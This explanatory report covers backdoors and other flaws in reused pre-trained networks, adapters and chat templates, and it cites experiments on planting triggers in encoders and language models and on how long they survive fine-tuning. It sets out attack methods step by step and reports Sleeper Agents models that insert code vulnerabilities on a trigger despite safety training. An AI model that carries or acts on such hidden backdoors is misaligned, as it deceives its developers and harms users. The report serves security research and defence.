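# Security flaws in pre-trained and open-source neural network components

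## Reused components and the ways they can be flawed

Most developers of AI systems start with components that other people have made and published, rather than training a neural network from scratch. These components include networks that have already gone through expensive training, small add-ons that change a network's behaviour, and the software that runs networks. If a component has a security flaw, an attacker may be able to steer the outputs of every system that includes it. For example, a face-recognition lock might open for a stranger, or a coding assistant might send out its user's passwords. Some flaws are deliberate, while others arise unintentionally in ordinary training.

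### The parts of a system

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Its architecture specifies how many layers it has, how wide they are and which feeds into which. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products and passes the sum on, usually after a simple step such as turning negative sums into zero. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the outputs fit a set of examples, and the weights end up holding everything the network has learned. This makes a network hard to inspect, because a list of several billion decimals has no equivalent of the line of ordinary code that gives an attacker access, which a programmer may find by reviewing the code.

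Image and speech systems usually consist of an encoder and a head. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2018) illustrate this in *Model-Reuse Attacks on Deep Learning Systems* with a skin cancer screening system. The encoder, *f*, turns a photograph *x* into a list of numbers *v* = *f*(*x*), called features, which capture properties such as texture. The head, *g*, turns the features into a verdict *y* = *g*(*v*), benign or malignant, so the whole system is *g*(*f*(*x*)). The encoder is harder to make, so developers download one already trained on a very large collection of everyday images, attach a new head, and fine-tune the system, which means training it further on their own medical images. They can train only the head and leave the encoder unchanged, or adjust both.

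An adapter takes even fewer resources to make. The most common type, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves the original weights unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller matrices to a large weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million weights, a rank-8 adapter needs 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many.

Language models also need a tokenizer, a chat template and a runtime library. The tokenizer splits text into pieces called tokens and gives each a number, because the network can only calculate with numbers. The chat template is a small program that comes with the model and turns a conversation into the exact text the model receives. It marks where the user's turn begins and can add standing instructions. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* describes the template as a persistent layer that acts every time the model runs, whether or not the user knows it is there.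 The runtime library opens the model's files and does the arithmetic, often on a quantised copy of the weights, which stores each number with fewer bits to save memory.

Besides fine-tuning, *An Empirical Study of Artifacts and Security Risks in the Pre-trained Model* (Jiang, Synovic and colleagues, 2022) lists compression, labelling data for other models, and distillation, in which a smaller "student" network learns to imitate the original, as forms of reuse. Labelling passes on only the model's outputs, not its weights, but a malicious model can still do harm because its wrong labels end up in the training data of the next model.

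### From Kimi K2.5 to Composer 2

In March 2026, Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, launched Composer 2, a model that edits code and runs commands on a programmer's behalf. Composer 2 is based on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot confirmed this after reports about the base model, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), and added that Cursor uses Kimi K2.5 through a third company, Fireworks AI, under a commercial agreement.

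Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, a model with 1.04 trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active at a time. Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 based on internal tests of coding knowledge and related abilities, and on how efficiently it runs. The company continued the pre-training on a large body of text, mostly code, first in sequences of 32,000 tokens and later of 256,000, then briefly fine-tuned the model on selected coding tasks. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempted each task several times in simulated Cursor sessions, and training adjusted the weights to favour the attempts that received more reward. Cursor also trained some new layers from scratch to predict several tokens ahead, which speeds up replies. On the company's own benchmark, Composer 2 scored 61.3, compared with 36.0 for Kimi K2.5.

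Cursor trained Composer 2 extensively from the downloaded Kimi K2.5 weights, and the reinforcement learning could change every weight. But the changes at each step were small. Cursor found that the difference between one version of the trillion-parameter model's weights and the next compressed to a few gigabytes. Small changes add up, but Composer 2 is still a heavily revised Kimi K2.5 rather than a new network, so any hidden behaviour in the base model would remain unless training removed it. Cursor also used the open-source libraries PyTorch and Ray for training, and another company, Fireworks AI, ran the model during reinforcement learning. The successor, Composer 2.5, starts from the same open weights, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

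None of these documents reports a flaw in Kimi K2.5. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites Composer 2 only as an example of a common arrangement, in which the developer controls the later training but starts with weights that another party produced.

### How widely developers reuse components

The clearest measurement of how many projects reuse pre-trained networks is old. Ji and colleagues identified 16,167 GitHub repositories that were active in 2016 (at least ten commits) and whose description files contained machine-learning terms. Of these, 2,220 (13.7%) used at least one of five pre-trained image networks, and 931 used the VGG family. The figure is a lower bound on reuse in general, because the count left out language models, speech models and every other image network. It is also weak evidence about deployed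 products, since public code is often experimental.

A recent share to compare with it is hard to find, but there are counts of the models on Hugging Face, the largest model hub, where anyone can upload a model. Jiang and colleagues found 60,904 public models there in 2022. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) covers 1.86 million, and *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,669,509, collected on 28 February 2026. By November 2026, a security researcher was able to scan 3.27 million (*Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян*, a 2026 report on the Russian technology site iXBT), more than fifty times the number found four years earlier.

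Most of those uploads get little use. Wu and colleagues excluded recent repositories and those too small to hold a serious model, and 93% of the remaining 967,002 had fewer than two likes. *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse* (2026) reports that 2.24% of models (57,414) were linked to at least one public application on the hub. Downloads are also concentrated. In *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), 49.6% of downloads between June 2020 and August 2025 went to the 2,875 models that had ranked among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week. (Hugging Face (2026) attributes the same 49.6% to the top 200 models alone, which looks like a misreading of that sample.) A flaw would therefore reach almost nobody through a typical upload but could reach a very large number of systems through one of the most popular models.

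A flaw in a model could also spread to the models derived from it. Laufer and colleagues drew family trees of models, and the one for IBM's Granite 3.1 contains 146 descendants over five generations. Five fine-tuned versions and thirteen quantised ones derive directly from the base. The counts are far higher for Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, though they depend on what qualifies as a derivative. Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 in March 2026, or over 200,000 with every model that carries a Qwen tag. Its August report, which Constellation Research quotes, gives 151,448, and Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that there were more than 300,000. Many of these come from what Longpre and colleagues call intermediaries, people who quantise, adapt and repackage other people's models, so a developer who downloads "Qwen" may well get a copy uploaded by someone they don't know.

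### Three kinds of flaw

The most studied flaws are those that attackers plant in the weights. These are typically backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger, a pattern or condition the attacker chose. The attacker controls the component until the developer downloads it. The developer then controls the head, the training data and the fine-tuning, usually without knowing about the flaw.

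Studies differ in whether the attacker also controls the inputs, which affects how alarming their results are. In the model-reuse attack of Ji and colleagues, the attacker has no such control, but alters an encoder so that the finished system misclassifies one particular input, for example by identifying a photograph of the attacker as somebody else. The attacker does not need to know the head, the developer's data or the method of tuning. In the attack of Zhan and colleagues, the attacker supplies a language model and can also leave the trigger where the finished agent is likely to look, such as in a file in a software repository. This attacker knows the kind of task and the surrounding program that lets the model use tools, but never sees the developer's training data. An altered component can also arrive in an update. Ji and colleagues point out that developers who chose carefully at the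 start may later swap in a new version without much inspection.

An attacker can also plant a flaw in the adapter, tokenizer, chat template or model code without changing the weights. In November 2026, for example, attackers altered a chat template so that the model began each reply with a command for the user to run. Such an attacker needs to control only the template, not the input, because the template acts on every conversation. The developer still controls the weights, but fine-tuning them doesn't change the template. However, unlike a weight file, a template is readable text, so a developer who thinks to open it has a fair chance of seeing what is wrong.

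Ordinary training leaves networks with weak spots that nobody planted. The best-known example is the adversarial example, an input altered so slightly that a person might not notice, but which the model gets wrong. Here the attacker controls only the input. Reuse helps the attacker because, if a system contains a public encoder, they can download the same encoder, search at leisure for inputs that confuse it, and then try those inputs on the system. As before, the developer controls everything after the download, but checking who made the component doesn't help, because the maker did nothing wrong.

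All three kinds work through the system's outputs. A load-time attack instead runs malicious code on the user's machine as soon as a model file is opened, regardless of what the model would have answered. Jiang and colleagues likewise distinguish attacks that change a model's input–output behaviour from attacks that add side effects. Load-time attacks usually use pickle, a Python file format that allows code to run during loading. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes two models in which such code opened a connection that gave an attacker access to the machine. A file format that can hold only numbers prevents load-time attacks of this kind but not backdoors, which consist of numbers.

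The template attack of November 2026 combined malware in the model file with manipulated model output. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* explains that the attackers had appended a Windows program after the weights, in a part of the file that runtime libraries do not read. Opening the file was harmless, because the program ran only if the user followed the command in the model's reply.

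### Three measures and a worked example

Researchers use three numbers to describe a backdoor. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the system does what the attacker wants. The false triggering rate is the share of clean inputs on which it does the same. Clean accuracy is the share of clean inputs that the system gets right. An ordinary test measures only clean accuracy.

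Suppose a company installs face recognition at a door, using a downloaded encoder with a backdoor meant to make the system identify anyone wearing a certain pair of glasses as the director. The system is tested on photographs of 100 other employees, first without the glasses and then with them. The figures below are invented, but their pattern is typical.

| Result | Honest encoder | Backdoored encoder |
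|---|---|---|
| Clean photographs with the right name | 96 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Clean photographs with the director's name | 0 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| Photographs with the glasses and the director's name | 0 of 100 | 94 of 100 |

The backdoored system has an ASR of 94%, a false triggering rate of 1% and a clean accuracy of 95%. The company's acceptance test contains only ordinary photographs, so it measures only the clean accuracy. Even if the company compared the system with one using a benign encoder, the difference of one photograph in 100 would mean little, because chance alone moves a score of this size by about two points either way. Real attacks can leave a smaller gap. In the speech recognition experiment of Ji and colleagues, systems with the benign and malicious encoders differed in accuracy by less than 0.2% on inputs the attacker had not targeted, a difference a developer would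 attribute to randomness in training.

A larger test does not help much. If a share *p* of the test inputs happens to contain the trigger, then

measured accuracy = (1 − *p*) × clean accuracy + *p* × accuracy on triggered inputs.

If the glasses appear in one test photograph in a thousand, the score drops by less than a tenth of a point. The company would have to include the trigger in the test on purpose, but it does not know what the trigger is. Guessing is hopeless even if the company knows that the trigger is a black-and-white patch of three by three pixels, because such a patch has about 25 million possible combinations of pattern and position in a 224-by-224 image. Attackers can also use triggers other than patches.

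Small samples also limit what researchers can claim about the backdoors they build themselves. Zhan and colleagues test each of their models on 100 triggered inputs and 100 clean counterparts, a common sample size when each input is a long working session. Each input changes the result by one percentage point, so attack success rates of 7% and 8% differ by a single case. A backdoor that misfires on 3% of clean inputs would still have about a one in twenty chance of showing no misfires in 100, so a measured false triggering rate of 0% also needs careful interpretation.

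## Experiments with flaws planted in image and speech encoders

A developer who downloads an encoder usually retrains part of the finished system, which might disable a backdoor planted beforehand. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) tested this with traffic signs and found that a backdoor survived retraining, though in a weak form. Later attacks gave the attacker much more control over the result, and some recent ones target the encoders that process images for language models.

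### From American to Swedish traffic signs

Gu and colleagues started with a network that finds and classifies American traffic signs, trained on 8,612 photographs. They planted the backdoor by adding mislabelled copies of training photographs with a small picture on the sign, such as a yellow square the size of a Post-it note. The resulting network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network without the backdoor. The researchers also stuck a Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

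They then retrained a backdoored network on clean photographs of Swedish signs, as a developer in Sweden might. They kept the convolutional layers, which serve as the encoder, and trained the last three layers from scratch to sort signs into five Swedish categories instead of three American ones.

| Swedish network built on | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on signs with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
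| Honest American network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored American network | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored network, strengthened 20 times | 68.3% | 45.1% |

The trigger lowered the second network's accuracy by 13.3 points, compared with 2.5 for the clean network, so the backdoor had survived. But the network still got more than 60% of the marked signs right. To strengthen the attack, Gu and colleagues looked for units in the last convolutional layer that were active only when the trigger was present. They found three groups of these units, which also responded to the trigger in the Swedish network. Multiplying the weights that lead into them by 20 produced the results in the last row of the table. The 25% drop in the paper's abstract comes from this strengthened version, whose accuracy on marked signs is 25 points below the clean network's. Its accuracy on unmarked signs is also 4.4 points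 lower, which a careful developer might notice.

The attacker in this experiment could make the Swedish network misclassify signs but could not choose which wrong category it produced. The developer had trained the new layers without any signs carrying the trigger, so training did not link the units that respond to the trigger to any particular Swedish category.

### Moving one input to another class

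Ji and colleagues gave the attacker that choice by working directly on the features. To pass as a company's director, for instance, their attacker needs a photograph of himself (the target input) and one of the director (the reference input). He changes the encoder in four steps:

1. He makes near-copies of both photographs. A search finds the parts of each image that matter most for its classification, and he replaces much of the rest with random noise. The attack has to work on such copies because the image that reaches the system may differ slightly from the one he prepared.
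2. He finds the features that matter. For each feature, he divides its average over the near-copies by its standard deviation. A feature with the values 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1 scores 40, while one with the values 1, 4 and 7 scores only 1.3. High-scoring features are large and steady, so a head probably relies on them.
3. He selects weights in one layer. For each weight, he calculates how far a small change would move the target's features towards the reference's, and how much it would disturb the reference's own features. In the usual setting, a weight must be in the top 5% of its layer for moving the target and in the bottom 5% for disturbing the reference.
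4. He changes those weights slightly and goes back to the second step, until the target's features stop moving.

The limit on disturbing the reference keeps the attack hidden. Without the developer's data, the attacker cannot measure the effect on other inputs, so he uses the reference as a stand-in for all of them.

Ji and colleagues tested malicious encoders on four systems. Three were classifiers, and for each of these the researchers chose 100 target inputs that the unmodified system had classified correctly. They made a separate malicious encoder for each target input. The developer then retrained the whole system, including the encoder.

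| System | Pre-trained network | Developer's data | ASR | Clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer screening | Inception.v3 | 3,239 photographs, three diagnoses | 98% | 0.3 points |
| Speech recognition | Pannous | 4,684 recordings of spoken digits | 96% | 0.6 points |
| Face recognition | VGG-16 | 25,000 photographs of 500 people | 97% | 0.3 points |

The gap of under 0.2% mentioned earlier for speech comes from the encoder's pre-training data. A developer would see the table's 0.6-point gap, or about six of the 937 test recordings.

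The fourth system steers a car. Three encoders process images from the left, centre and right cameras, and a head turns their features into a steering angle. Without malicious encoders, the system had a mean squared error of 0.018. With one malicious encoder, the error on the targeted scenes rose to 0.22, about twelve times as much, and with three malicious encoders working together it reached 0.67.

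Ji and colleagues also tested other designs of the head. In skin cancer screening, the ASR was 99% with an extra fully connected layer, 94% with a residual block and 80% with a convolutional layer. Only 73% of the malicious encoders worked with every design. This figure is more relevant than the 98% to an attacker who has to publish one encoder and wait for someone to use it. The attacker would also have to find good settings without access to the finished system. When the researchers selected the top 1% of weights instead of the top 5%, the ASR fell to 76% for skin cancer and 67% for faces.

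The near-copies were also an easier test than real conditions would be. The researchers made them by adding noise to the original file, whereas a camera would take a new photograph from another angle and in different light. They tested near-copies only for targets on which the attack had already worked.

When Ji and colleagues removed half the filters from the face encoder, both the attack success rate and the clean accuracy were lower than with the full encoder. They attribute this to a large network's ability to memorise a single odd case without changing its behaviour elsewhere. If so, modern encoders should be easier to attack than the small networks used in older experiments, although this experiment compared only three sizes of one network.

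### Backdoors for people who are not in the system yet

A backdoor can affect far more inputs than the single one in Ji and colleagues' attack. In *Regula Sub-rosa*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) built "latent backdoors", which target classes that the published network does not have. For example, an attacker might publish a network that recognises celebrities, with a backdoor for an employee of some company. The backdoor has no effect until the company builds its own face recognition from the network and adds that employee. Anyone who shows the trigger is then recognised as the employee. Testing every label of the published network would not reveal the backdoor, because the employee is not among them.

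The attacker first gives the network a temporary final layer and trains it on pictures of the employee and of other people. He then computes a trigger, a patterned square covering 4% of the image, that brings the features of any face close to the employee's at a chosen layer. Next he adjusts the weights to minimise

classification error + λ × distance between the triggered features and the employee's features,

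where λ sets the balance between normal accuracy and the backdoor. Finally, he puts the original last layer back and publishes the network, with advice on which layers to leave frozen, meaning unchanged, during retraining. Such advice is normal, so it attracts no attention. The computed pattern is essential, since random patterns succeeded less than 20% of the time on traffic signs.

With at most 50 pictures of the target, Yao and colleagues reached an ASR of 96.6% for handwritten digits and 100% for traffic signs, faces and irises. A single picture was enough for an average of 92.4% on faces but only 46.6% on digits, where the network was much smaller. The loss of accuracy on clean images varied by task. The face system built on the backdoored network got 91.8% of clean images right, compared with 97.4% for one built on a network without the backdoor. That gap is large, though the researchers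 call the two comparable. A developer who had both networks would choose the one without the backdoor, but most developers have only the network they downloaded.

In these tests, the attacker's pictures of the target came from the same collection as the developer's training data, which is unrealistic. Yao and colleagues therefore repeated the attack with pictures an outsider could get. Phone photographs of stop signs on American streets gave a success rate of 100%. For irises, they cropped the eyes from five portraits found online and reached 90.8% against a system trained on photographs of eight volunteers. For politicians, online portraits gave 99.8% with one target, but the rate fell to 60% when the network contained backdoors for nine possible future presidents.

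The attacker needs few pictures but has to know a good deal about the future system. They must guess that somebody will reuse a network trained on celebrity faces for iris recognition, that the target will be enrolled, and which layers the developer will freeze.

### One reference image and a shared set of features

*BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) attacks encoders trained without labels. Some of these learn to give similar features to two altered versions of the same image. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million captioned images to give matching images and texts similar features. The attacker needs a clean encoder, a trigger, unlabelled images and at least one reference image of the class they want the system to predict.

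Let *f* be the honest encoder, *f*′ the malicious one, *r* the reference image, *x* an ordinary image and *x*⊕*e* the same image with the trigger *e*. The function *s* is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of features point in the same direction. For one trigger and one reference image, the attacker starts from *f* and minimises *L*₀ + λ₁*L*₁ + λ₂*L*₂, where

*L*₀ = −average of *s*(*f*′(*x*⊕*e*), *f*′(*r*)),

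*L*₁ = −*s*(*f*′(*r*), *f*(*r*)),

*L*₂ = −average of *s*(*f*′(*x*), *f*(*x*)).

Lowering *L*₀ gives every image with the trigger almost the same features as the reference. *L*₁ keeps the reference's features as they were in the clean encoder, and *L*₂ does the same for clean images.

An invented example with an encoder that produces two features shows why a head trained only on clean data inherits the flaw. Clean stop signs lie near (1, 4) and clean speed-limit signs near (4, 1), so the head learns to output "speed limit" if the first number is larger and "stop" otherwise. The clean encoder maps a stop sign with a sticker to (1.2, 3.9), and the head correctly outputs "stop". The attacker's reference is a speed-limit sign at (4, 1), whose cosine similarity to the stop sign with the sticker is 0.52. Training on *L*₀ raises this to more than 0.99, and the malicious encoder maps the same stop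 sign to (3.9, 1.1), so the head outputs "speed limit". The head's rule is correct for every clean sign, and training on the clean encoder's features would have produced the same rule, because *L*₁ and *L*₂ kept the clean features in place.

Another head might draw the boundary elsewhere, but if it puts (4, 1) on the speed-limit side, it will very likely put (3.9, 1.1) there too. The attacker therefore does not need to know the head, but the attack does depend on the head classifying the reference correctly, which is a real weakness. Jia and colleagues tried three photographs of trucks from the internet. One gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.73%. The other two, which the finished system misclassified, gave 11.64% and 0.23%. Using all three together gave 99.24%, so an attacker can guard against this weakness by collecting several references.

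All three parts of the loss are necessary. Without *L*₀, the ASR fell to 9.48%, and without *L*₁ to 59.15%. Leaving out *L*₂ reduced clean accuracy from about 76% to 50% and made the attack fail, because the system no longer recognised the reference image.

Most of these tests used 32-by-32-pixel images with a 10-by-10-pixel white square, which covers nearly a tenth of the image. Jia and colleagues also attacked two encoders that developers used in practice. The attack success rate was at least 98.9% for Google's ImageNet encoder and 99.3% for CLIP, with a white square covering 5% of the image. They attacked CLIP using a small public image collection, without needing OpenAI's training data.

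CLIP can also classify images without a trained head, by comparing their features with those of sentences such as "A photo of a truck". The attack succeeded on at least 99.8% of triggered images in this setting too. The 100% success rate on house numbers means little, however, because the system classified only 11.2% of clean house numbers correctly, and CLIP without the backdoor already assigned 53.6% of the triggered images to the target class.

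*BadEncoder* showed that one compromised encoder can pass backdoors to several downstream tasks if the attacker chooses those tasks in advance. Jia and colleagues attacked three tasks at once, with success rates of 93% to 100%, after preparing a trigger and a reference image for each. On a task the attacker had not considered, a triggered image might still produce strange features, but the attacker would not have chosen the answer. The paper is now the standard reference for the broader claim that one bad encoder can compromise many systems. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of risks to robots and other physical systems, states that a compromised encoder passes its backdoor to all downstream tasks, which the experiments do not show.

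### Encoders that feed language models

Many vision encoders now supply images to a language model that describes them or answers questions about them. A backdoor in such an encoder can change a whole description instead of a single label. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, made such systems describe things that were not in the picture by altering only the encoder. Their attack, BadVision, succeeded more than 99% of the time on two types of encoder and caused a relative error of 77.6% in visual understanding across benchmarks.

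How success is defined matters more when a model outputs free text than when it outputs labels. *BackdoorIDS* (2026), which tests a detection method on BadVision and several older attacks, uses "plane" as the target and counts an attack as successful if the caption mentions a plane. A typical caption describes a large airplane parked on a runway. The trigger is a computed pattern blended into the entire 336 by 336 pixel image. This suits an attacker who can upload a prepared file, but against a camera it would be much harder to use than a sticker on a stop sign.

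The same tests include BadCLIP, which plants a backdoor in CLIP, here with "banana" as the target. For *BadEncoder*, the tests still use an encoder trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images, with a white patch in the corner as the trigger. Results published in 2026 therefore do not always come from models of the size typical in 2026, so it helps to check which encoder a reported percentage refers to.

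Triggers have also become harder to see. *The Platonic Defense* (2026) traces their development from visible patches to patterns hidden in an image's frequencies, and to attacks that keep the overall distribution of features close to normal. It also describes an attack, which Carlini and Terzis first demonstrated, that adds poisoned examples to the large datasets from which encoders learn. An honest company that trains on this data can build the backdoor into its own encoder, so developers can receive a planted flaw even from a trustworthy publisher.

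Attackers who publish a modified encoder have more freedom than outsiders, because they have the weights and can train them as they like. *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (2025) objects that most attacks on these models assume access to their internals or a changed training objective, which is unrealistic for an outsider. Both assumptions are realistic for someone who publishes the encoder. Such an attacker may not need the original training data either. VLOOD, an attack described in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026), uses other data and still reaches high success rates while keeping the descriptions consistent with the image.

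Speech experiments have moved beyond the ten spoken digits of Ji and colleagues. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025) studies language models that take speech as input, using four large encoders (WavLM, HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper) and tasks that include transcription and recognising a speaker's emotion, gender and age. In *You Are the Trigger* (2026), the trigger is a particular person's voice, so the attacker does not have to add anything to the recording. A compromised Whisper transcribes everyone else faithfully but changes what that person said, and any program that uses the transcript receives the altered words. There is no suspicious sound or sticker for the victim to avoid, and testers will miss the flaw unless they happen to include that person. Disguising the voice made the backdoor less likely to activate, but an attacker who prepared for this defence got around it.

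### What happens when developers retrain the encoder

Retraining only the head leaves a backdoor in the encoder intact. The evidence on retraining the encoder itself is mixed. Ji and colleagues let the developer adjust every weight for 500 passes over the training data, and the attack success rate stayed around 96% in the skin cancer experiment. In their speech system, further training easily erased changes to weights near the output, while changes in the middle layers lasted best.

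Yao and colleagues got the opposite result. They planted a face backdoor at layer 14 of 16, and it worked as long as the developer retrained only later layers. When the developer also retrained any earlier layer, the attack success rate fell to 0%. Both groups used a 16-layer VGG network for faces, so the architecture does not explain the difference. One possible reason is that Ji and colleagues' encoder only has to map one input and its near-copies to the wrong features, whereas a latent backdoor has to map every face with the trigger to the target's features, and retraining may disrupt that more easily. Neither study tested this explanation, and their data and training settings also differed.

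For speech, *You Are the Trigger* reports that fine-tuning on clean recordings removes the voice backdoor. The researchers could check this because they had planted the backdoor themselves, but a developer could not make the same check. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of an American intelligence research programme, still describes complete removal as an unsolved problem.

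Many developers would not retrain the encoder. Yao and colleagues found that retraining more layers on the same small dataset was safer but reduced accuracy. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) notes that developers typically leave CLIP frozen when they build it into larger systems. The frozen encoders in *BadEncoder* match this common practice, even though they may look like an easy case for the attacker.

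*Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes a backdoor that stays dormant in a published encoder until a developer fine-tunes the encoder on clean data. Tests run before fine-tuning could miss the backdoor even if they use the right trigger, so the developer would have to repeat them on the finished system. The attacker prepares the backdoor with substitute data for the kind of task he expects, and the paper does not claim that the backdoor works on unrelated tasks.

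## Experiments on whether backdoors in language models survive further training

Developers often leave a downloaded image encoder frozen, but many who download a language model train all of its weights. A backdoor in such a model has to survive thousands of weight updates by someone who doesn't know it is there. Researchers have found results ranging from complete removal of the backdoor to a 100% success rate for the backdoor after fine-tuning.

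### Training a backdoor not to conflict with fine-tuning

In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) attacked BERT, an early language model that developers fine-tune to classify text. Their triggers were rare letter pairs such as "cf". The attack was meant to make the fine-tuned model classify any film review containing a trigger as positive and, in other tests, let toxic messages or spam through. The researchers measured the label flip rate, which is the attack success rate on inputs whose correct label differs from the one the attacker wants.

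The simplest attack is to train BERT on mislabelled examples that contain the trigger and then publish the model. This sometimes worked, but fine-tuning could undo it. When the attacker used reviews from the film site IMDb and the developer fine-tuned on a different film-review dataset, the trigger flipped the model's classification of only 14.5% of reviews. Accuracy on reviews without the trigger also fell to 83.1%, compared with 92.9% for a BERT without the backdoor.

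A short calculation shows when fine-tuning weakens a backdoor. Training lowers a number called the loss, which is small when the model gives the desired outputs. Let *L*_b be the backdoor loss, which is small when the model does what the attacker wants on triggered inputs. Its gradient *g*_b lists, for each weight, how fast this loss rises as the weight increases. The developer's own loss has another gradient, *g*_d. The developer does not know about *L*_b and takes a step that lowers only their own loss:

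new weights = old weights − η*g*_d,

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. For any small change in the weights, the backdoor loss changes by approximately the dot product of *g*_b and that change, meaning that one multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results. Here the change is −η*g*_d, so

change in *L*_b ≈ −η (*g*_b · *g*_d).

If the dot product is negative, the developer's step raises the backdoor loss and weakens the backdoor. If it is positive, the developer strengthens the backdoor without knowing it.

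In an invented model with two weights, the learning rate is 0.01 and the backdoor loss is 0.20, which corresponds to an 82% probability of the attacker's output. If the gradient of the backdoor loss, *g*_b, is (3, −2) and the gradient of the further-training loss, *g*_d, is (1, 4), their dot product is 3 − 8 = −5, so one training step raises the backdoor loss by 0.05 and the probability falls to 78%. If the attacker instead publishes weights at which *g*_b is the same but *g*_d is (4, 1), the dot product is 12 − 2 = 10, so the loss falls by 0.10 and the probability rises to 90%. This approximation holds only for one small step. Both gradients change as the weights move, so a backdoor that the first step strengthens may not survive thousands of steps.

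Kurita and colleagues used this relation in their attack. While planting the backdoor, they penalised weights at which the dot product was negative. An attacker without the developer's data cannot calculate *g*_d exactly, so the researchers estimated it from a public dataset for a similar task. They also gave each trigger word a starting representation close to those of words typical of the target class, such as "great" for positive reviews. Rare trigger words also help the attacker, because fine-tuning hardly changes the weights that represent a word if it hardly appears in the developer's data.

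The table shows the results of the combined method. In the more aggressive fine-tuning, the developer used a learning rate two and a half times as high and updated the weights after every 8 examples instead of every 32.

| Task | Data the attacker had | Flipped after usual fine-tuning | Flipped after aggressive fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | The developer's | 100% | 63.1% |
| Film reviews | Other reviews | 100% | 50.0% to 55.8% |
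| Toxic messages | The developer's | 100% | 100% |
| Toxic messages | Other messages | 96.7% to 100% | 81.7% to 91.3% |
| Spam | The developer's | 57.8% | not reported |
| Spam | Other emails | 60.5% | not reported |

On film reviews, the systems built on the backdoored BERT lost less than one point of clean accuracy under the usual settings. Spam filters were harder to attack, probably because spam emails contain so many other signs that they are spam. When the attacker had other emails, the finished filter's macro F1 on clean emails, a score that combines missed spam with false alarms, also fell from 99.0 to 68.8, which any developer would notice. Aggressive fine-tuning has a drawback too, since it lowered the film-review accuracy of a BERT with no backdoor by two points.

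The trigger can look ordinary. In another test, Kurita and colleagues used the names of five technology companies, and the model classified every negative review that mentioned one as positive. A company could use such a backdoor to improve its apparent reputation without anyone having to insert anything into the text.

### Safety training and poisoned documents

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues tested in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) whether safety training removes a backdoor from a language model that writes code. As Zhan and colleagues summarise it, the backdoored models inserted vulnerabilities into their code when the trigger was present, even after reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. In one configuration the share of vulnerable code rose slightly, which Hubinger and colleagues thought might be noise or a side effect of the model becoming more capable.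 They also found that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models.

In that study the researchers planted the backdoors after pre-training. An outsider could instead publish poisoned documents on the web and wait for a model maker to collect them. Earlier work assumed that the attacker needed a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, on datasets proportional to model size. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which consisted of an ordinary passage followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish.

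With 250 poisoned documents in their training data, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The attack failed with 100 documents. The number of poisoned documents therefore mattered far more than their share of the training text, and the largest model was no safer than the smallest, although it was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text.

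The training data of Apertus, a family of published language models, contains 50 conversations, each repeated twice, meant to make the model answer in German after a trigger. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Forensics* that the released models did not respond reliably to the trigger in preliminary tests. They suggest that there were too few examples. This would fit the failure with 100 documents, but later training could also have weakened the backdoor.

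Souly and colleagues got the same result for fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly affected the attack, as long as the poisoned examples were mixed in at random. They also taught a model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued its pre-training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The attack success rate started near 100% and slowly declined. The speed of the decline depended on how the poisoned examples had been spread over the earlier training, but the researchers tested only three arrangements and drew no conclusion about which makes a backdoor last longest.

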